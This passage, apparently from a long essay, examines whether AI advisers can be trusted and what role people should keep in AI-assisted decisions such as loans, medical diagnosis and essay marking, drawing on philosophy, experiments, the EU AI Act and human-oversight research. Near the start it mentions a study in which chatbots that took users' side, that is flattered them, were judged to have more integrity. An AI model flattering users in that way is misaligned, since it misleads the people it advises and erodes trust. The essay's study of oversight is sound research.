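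People's impressions are a poor substitute for such tests, since participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues saw more integrity in a chatbot that took their side. If users judge an adviser's character by how it makes them feel, they will place more moral trust in advisers that flatter them.

### Trust without motives

Some philosophers use a less demanding idea of trust that might not require testing motives. No definition of "trustworthy AI" is generally accepted. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) attributes this to conflicting worldviews rather than a technical gap that more research would close.

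*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what you need. The affective account adds that you expect them to act out of goodwill towards you, and the normative account adds that you expect them to act because they ought to. Ryan argues that AI can meet only the rational account, which describes reliance rather than trust. If something you only rely on fails, you can be disappointed but not betrayed. Ryan also warns that talk of trusting AI shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it. On this view, the conservators could trust the developers to be open about the system's limits, but could only rely on the system itself. They would then need a record of the developers' conduct.

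Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reject the demand for goodwill. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and derive an AI system's obligations from its function. A heart should pump blood because that is its function, although it has no motives. In the same sense, a system for diagnosing cancer should detect cancer, and it is trustworthy if it is disposed to do so when working normally in normal conditions. Kelp and Simion add that telling people merely to rely on such a system may not persuade those who distrust it, and that patients could suffer as a result.

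Critics object that a system's function can conflict with its users' interests. The function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching, and it might do this very well by promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, which is a narrower claim than being trustworthy in general. The reply is consistent, but users still have to find out what a system's function is and whether it serves them. For example, a loan system can be perfectly trustworthy at protecting the bank without benefiting the applicants it refuses.

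The account also has difficulty with novel tasks, because the conservators don't know whether an unfamiliar plastic counts as normal conditions for their system. To find out, they would need a track record of how the system performs on such plastics.

A related dispute is whether people can trust a system that nobody can explain. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that explanations are necessary only for kinds of trust that are inappropriate for AI. In an interview for ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron imagined finding an alien device in a field that is very good at suggesting recipes you like. Baron argued that after using it for long enough, you could reasonably rely on it even if nobody could ever explain how it worked. Fan (2025) replied that opacity disqualifies a system as an object of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues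 that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows, provided the trust is soundly based on past experience.

Baron's example is persuasive because you taste every meal. If the device advised you on storing plastics for twenty years, you would have no such experience to generalise from, and Baron's argument would give you no reason to rely on the device. Fan's position might then seem more attractive, since an explanation could make up for the missing record to the extent that someone can check it.

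### Evidence from outside the system

Computational reliabilism gives people a basis for relying on AI other than character or an explanation. It holds that someone is justified in believing a computer's result if the process that produced it yields true results often enough. People can look for signs of this without understanding how the system works. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, group these signs into three kinds: the system's technical performance, its grounding in established science, and how its results fare when other researchers debate them.

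Their example of debate concerns baricitinib, an arthritis drug that a system made by the company BenevolentAI identified as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase infections such as shingles in some patients, and the team behind the suggestion agreed and urged caution for them. The scrutiny improved the advice without anyone having to judge the system's motives. Before following the recommendation, the conservators could similarly ask colleagues at other museums to criticise it.

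Durán and Pozzi also describe the theory's weaknesses. A system can remain reliable overall and still tell one patient with cancer that they are healthy. Users rarely have every relevant sign of reliability, so they may give too much weight to the few they have. For example, someone who knows only how accurate a system was in the laboratory could rate it very differently if they also knew how it had done in hospitals.

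It can also be wrong to use a highly accurate system. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 percent accuracy. Even if the figure were right, a judge who sentenced someone for the shape of their nose would violate that person's rights. A reliability score doesn't measure this wrong, so some moral judgement is necessary. But the judge and the lawmakers who decide what counts as evidence can make that judgement even if the network has no conscience.

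In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) revise the theory to take account of the person using the system. They discuss a rescue robot that explores dangerous buildings and labels what it sees. When the screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may take it as certain, while someone who knows the robot's limits will look again. Although both see the same output, only the experienced operator forms beliefs reliably.

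They also argue that how reliable a process must be depends on what is morally at stake. For example, if wrong advice would do nine times as much harm as right advice would do good, a person should act on it only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. The adviser that declines to answer 80 percent of the time when it isn't competent reaches 87.5 percent, which would be enough for advice about a haircut but not about an irreplaceable object.

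Most users cannot work out these probabilities, so Schmidt and Blatt think that ordinary users and the public will depend mainly on certification by institutions that can test systems properly. A certifier could run the disguised honesty tests, repeat them after every update and find out who writes the system's instructions. A certificate would still cover only the kinds of task the certifier had tried, and no certifier has tried tasks involving the museum's new plastic.

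## What is left for people to do

Suppose a certifier approved an AI system that was almost always right about loans and as honest and considerate as the best human adviser. The bank could let it decide alone. Whether the loan officer should still take part depends on what the officer is there to do, which rules requiring human involvement seldom specify.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, trace the problem to a common mistake by lawmakers, who add a person to do what people do well and machines do badly, and expect to get the strengths of both. Working with a machine changes what people do, and often leaves them with tasks they do badly, such as staying alert for hours while nothing happens. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide first what the person is for, and they list nine possible reasons to include one, several of them unrelated to accuracy.

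### Six reasons for a human role

Their reasons include correcting errors, answering for the decision, giving the affected person a hearing, and being able to take over when the system fails. People also have to choose the standards a system must meet and supply the values its advice should serve. A better AI system would weaken some of these reasons much more than others:

| Reason for a human role | Would reliability weaken it? | Would moral trustworthiness weaken it? |
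|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Yes, greatly | Only where the AI notices its own errors |
| Choosing standards | No | A little |
| Supplying values | No | A little |
| Answering for the decision | No, though errors would be rarer | No |
| Giving the affected person a hearing | In part | In part |
| Keeping the skill to take over | Yes, but the skill becomes harder to keep | No |

People still have to choose the standard for judging AI advice, because nobody can measure reliability until somebody has chosen one. Even if a system correctly estimated every borrower's chance of defaulting, the bank would still have to decide whether to lend to people with a one in five chance. Experts still have to judge whether a valid computer-checked proof proves the announced theorem. A morally trustworthy system could point out harms that a standard hides, but decent people would still disagree about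 which standard to choose.

Values are also left to people, although people often confuse them with missing information. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a system estimates the risk of a treatment assuming that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. The patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions, so a doctor who knows this will adjust the estimate. A better system could ask the patient and make the same adjustment, so this part of the doctor's role might disappear. The patient would still have to decide whether to accept a transfusion, because that is a choice, not a prediction that a better system could make more accurately.

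Crootof and colleagues also mention keeping people involved to slow down processes that could do harm faster than anyone could stop them, and to protect jobs. Both reasons would still hold if AI improved, but neither involves the person in judging the advice.

### Answering for a decision and hearing the person affected

Someone who answers for a decision has to explain it, correct it if it was wrong, and accept blame or pay compensation. A more reliable AI system would make this necessary less often. A morally trustworthy system might explain itself and apologise, but it would have no money to compensate a family that lost its home. The company that built the system or the bank that used it would have the money, so whoever answers for the decision need not be the person working with the system.

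The person held responsible is often a poor choice. Crootof and colleagues argue that people can fairly bear responsibility only if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. They describe a collision involving the US Navy ship McCain, whose captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode. The captain did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The on-screen indicator of who was steering was too small for either helmsman to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

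M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame, as the front of a car absorbs an impact, and protect the system and its makers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that many failures in such arrangements are beyond the human's control, and recommends that UK and EU law assign responsibility without creating scapegoats.

The case for a hearing has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, a machine that makes an important decision about someone treats them as an object, however good the decision is, so no improvement in AI would answer the objection. In the weaker version, people need a chance to give their side, learn the reasons and contest the result. An AI system could provide some of that. For example, it could ask a loan applicant about three missed payments, and the applicant could explain that they were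 in hospital at the time.

People seem to care who decides. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the larger the AI's role in it, though the source of the data mattered far more than who or what made the decision. An official with no power to change the result can make a process seem legitimate just by listening politely, so a hearing is worth having only if the person who listens can overturn the decision.

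### When overriding the AI helps

Correcting errors is the most obvious reason for a human role, and it is the one that depends most on how accurate the AI is. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the person's. On two-option questions with independent errors, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so:

share of disagreements in which the AI is right = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If the AI is right 95 percent of the time and the person 80 percent, this is 0.19/0.23, or 83 percent. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer scores 95 percent, someone who always overrides it scores 80, and someone who tosses a coin at each disagreement scores 87.5. Only a person who settled every disagreement correctly would reach 99. The table shows what happens as the AI improves and the person stays at 80 percent:

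| AI's accuracy | How often they disagree | AI right when they disagree | Most that overriding could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 16 points |
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 8 points |
| 95% | 23% | 83% | 4 points |
| 99% | 21% | 96% | 0.8 points |

As AI systems improve, the number of disagreements falls only slowly, because most of the remaining ones are the person's own mistakes. With the best system, a checker would still disagree on a fifth of all cases but would be right in only one of every 26 disagreements. Even so, catching those errors could improve accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which is 8,000 fewer errors in a million decisions.

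By the same formula, overriding the AI improves accuracy only on the kinds of cases where the person is right more often than the AI. A loan officer who is right 80 percent of the time overall can beat the AI on some of them, for instance when the officer knows that an applicant's accounts are forged. A specific fact that the AI did not have is a better reason to override it than feeling sure. People in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were often wrong when they felt sure, so that feeling is not enough on its own.

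The calculation overstates how much a checker can add, because people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. If the person caught only half of the AI's errors instead of 80 percent, overriding could add at most 2.5 points to the 95 percent system's accuracy, down from 4.

### How well people check AI systems

Human review can be better than none. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations that no person had reviewed were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those that someone had. The reviewed cases may have been of a different kind, so review may not explain the whole difference. The reviewers also let through many false accusations.

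Experts can also rely on AI too little. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals diagnosed cases from knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy videos. They gave a diagnosis, saw one from a simulated AI system, and then gave a final answer. When the AI disagreed, they kept their own diagnosis 72 percent of the time. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was correct, the odds were nearly two to one that they kept their own. They seldom gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

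In most of the simulations, the AI was right about 80 percent of the time. The formula gives such an AI a 63 percent chance of being right when it disagrees with a doctor who is right 70 percent of the time. If that doctor held firm in 72 percent of disagreements, they would need to choose very well when to do so. Holding firm was more reasonable in the two simulations where the participants were more accurate than the AI on average. AI advice still improved accuracy, by an average of 2 percentage points according to the paper's summary and 3.5 according to its results.

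Cabitza and colleagues put appropriate reliance at only 28 percent, but this figure understates how well the participants did. When the participant and the AI were both right, the measure counted the case as appropriate only if the participant's confidence rose, so a doctor who was already certain of a correct diagnosis would lower the score.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave checkers a much easier job. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade should have been 8 for the teachers who saw four correct answers and 2 for those who saw only one. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and half that an AI system had, and asked them all what grade the work deserved.

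Teachers who left the grade they were shown unchanged would have been off by 3 points. When that grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were off by 1.38 points on average if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.58 if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the original grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

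The amount of error teachers left uncorrected under either label is more worrying than the effect of the label itself. They corrected only about half of the error when a mark was too harsh, and less when it was too generous, even though they had the answer key in front of them. They had little reason to try hard, since the reward was a donation of half a euro to charity. But real marking comes with no such answer key, and people who struggle to correct an obvious error will probably miss more of the subtle ones.

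The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54.

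Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was equally accurate on both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | If every disagreement ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column, which assumes independent errors, shows that the hotel task left more room to improve on the AI than the pair's result suggests. But people who were barely better than chance could not tell which of the AI's verdicts to reject. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, human checking works best on tasks where the checker is better than the AI, which are the tasks where people have the least reason to use AI.

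A newer analysis by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, is more hopeful. It re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers as they went along. With this feedback, people and AI together did better than the stronger of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations, and without it they did worse by 0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, with a gain of 0.30 if people got feedback and a clear loss of 0.31 if they did not.

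None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about those ten may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, Vaccaro and colleagues' average understates how well people do when they learn how their decisions turn out, and overstates it for the loan officer who reviews refusals, reads the system's explanations and never finds out which refusals were wrong.

### Staying able to take over

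Pilots have to be able to fly the plane if the autopilot fails, and a bank may need officers who can judge loans if its system breaks down. As a system improves, people need this skill less often but also get less practice. An officer who sees ten applications a day will come across an error about every 100 working days if the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and about every four years if it is wrong once in 10,000.

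An officer cannot keep a skill by using it once in four years, so the bank would have to provide practice. It could have officers decide some applications without seeing the system's recommendation, but an officer who is right 80 percent of the time will make more mistakes than a system that is right 99 percent of the time. If officers practice on old applications with known outcomes, the only drawback is the time it takes, and they also get the feedback they otherwise lack.

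Moral trustworthiness has no bearing on this. A considerate system that has stopped working is no more use than any other.

### Oversight rules and their critics

In Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), online workers predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release and whether borrowers would repay. An algorithm's advice generally made their predictions more accurate. But the workers could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better, and used it in racially biased ways.

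Green (2021) later reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and drew a harsher conclusion, arguing that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame. Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

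The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control, but they think organisations can design it better. They distinguish three aims of increasing difficulty: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than the person or the system could alone. They also divide the work among several people. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, a developer might watch for a gradual decline in the system's performance over thousands of scans, and a compliance officer might order changes to the system in response to patients' complaints.

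This partly answers Green's objection, because it no longer relies on one person to catch every error. Some of the wider monitoring works without ground truth. If a bank's refusals doubled in a week, somebody should investigate, even though nobody knows which refusals were wrong. But Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, and the bank can't observe the harm of a wrong refusal. It could instead test the overseers by giving them old applications with known outcomes, attaching deliberately wrong recommendations, and counting how many of these they catch among their usual work. That would supply some of the evidence Green asks for.

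Green's critique also applies mainly to correcting errors. A person who can't spot a wrong prediction may still give an applicant a fair hearing. The evidence against human checking is therefore a reason to stop relying on people to catch errors, but not to remove them from every part of the decision.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to use it in a particular case. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act places too much of the responsibility for over-reliance on the companies that supply systems, because the design of the work and its setting also cause it. Making overseers aware of over-reliance may not help much, since Cau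 and Spano found that telling people they were overconfident did not make them better calibrated. The article also doesn't mention under-reliance, which was more common than over-reliance among the medical professionals.

These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to the law firm VdA, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The new timetable covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness or mark students' work generally fall under the earlier date.

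In November 2026, the UK government called for humans to remain in control of AI. That could mean that a person approves every decision, or that people choose the standards and can switch the system off. The evidence on checking counts against approving every decision as a way to improve accuracy, but it does not apply to the second kind of control.

### Who does what when an AI system marks essays

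No one can establish an essay's true mark independently of the markers. *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a test in which three leading AI systems marked more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The systems gave the same degree class as the human markers about half the time, and often misjudged the best and worst essays.

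A department that wants to use such a system should first find out how often its own examiners agree, for example by having two of them mark the same 60 essays separately. A system that agrees with them on the class half the time is about as consistent as a colleague if the examiners agree with each other 55 percent of the time, but much less consistent if they agree 90 percent of the time.

The examiners should choose the standard before marking begins. They have to decide, for example, whether an original but untidy argument deserves a higher mark than a polished summary. In the Cambridge study, the AI systems rewarded style over substance, so a department that doesn't decide may get a standard it would not have chosen.

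An examiner should then mark each essay without seeing the AI's mark, because the Greek teachers stayed too close to a grade they had already seen. The AI can serve as the second marker. Where the two marks differ by a whole class, another examiner should read the essay without knowing either mark. People should also read the essays that the AI places in the middle, not only those at the top and bottom, because that is where brilliant work will be if the system underrates it.

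Some grading decisions depend on information and values that are not in the essay. Among the Greek teachers who expressed reservations about AI grading, three in four raised moral concerns, such as how to grade a girl whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. Better marking would not resolve such cases. The department should decide openly which circumstances count and apply the rule to every student, because relying on each examiner's sympathy would favour students whose examiner knows their story.

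A student who disputes a mark should be able to put their case to an examiner with the power to change it. The examiner who gave the mark should answer for it, and the head of department should answer for the choice of AI system. An examiner who has ten minutes to approve 100 AI marks can't reasonably answer for any of them.

Because the examiners mark first, they keep their skill. If the department later lets the AI mark first to save money, examiners should still mark a random sample of essays unaided each term. Otherwise, students who appeal will get a second opinion from someone who has not marked an essay alone in years.
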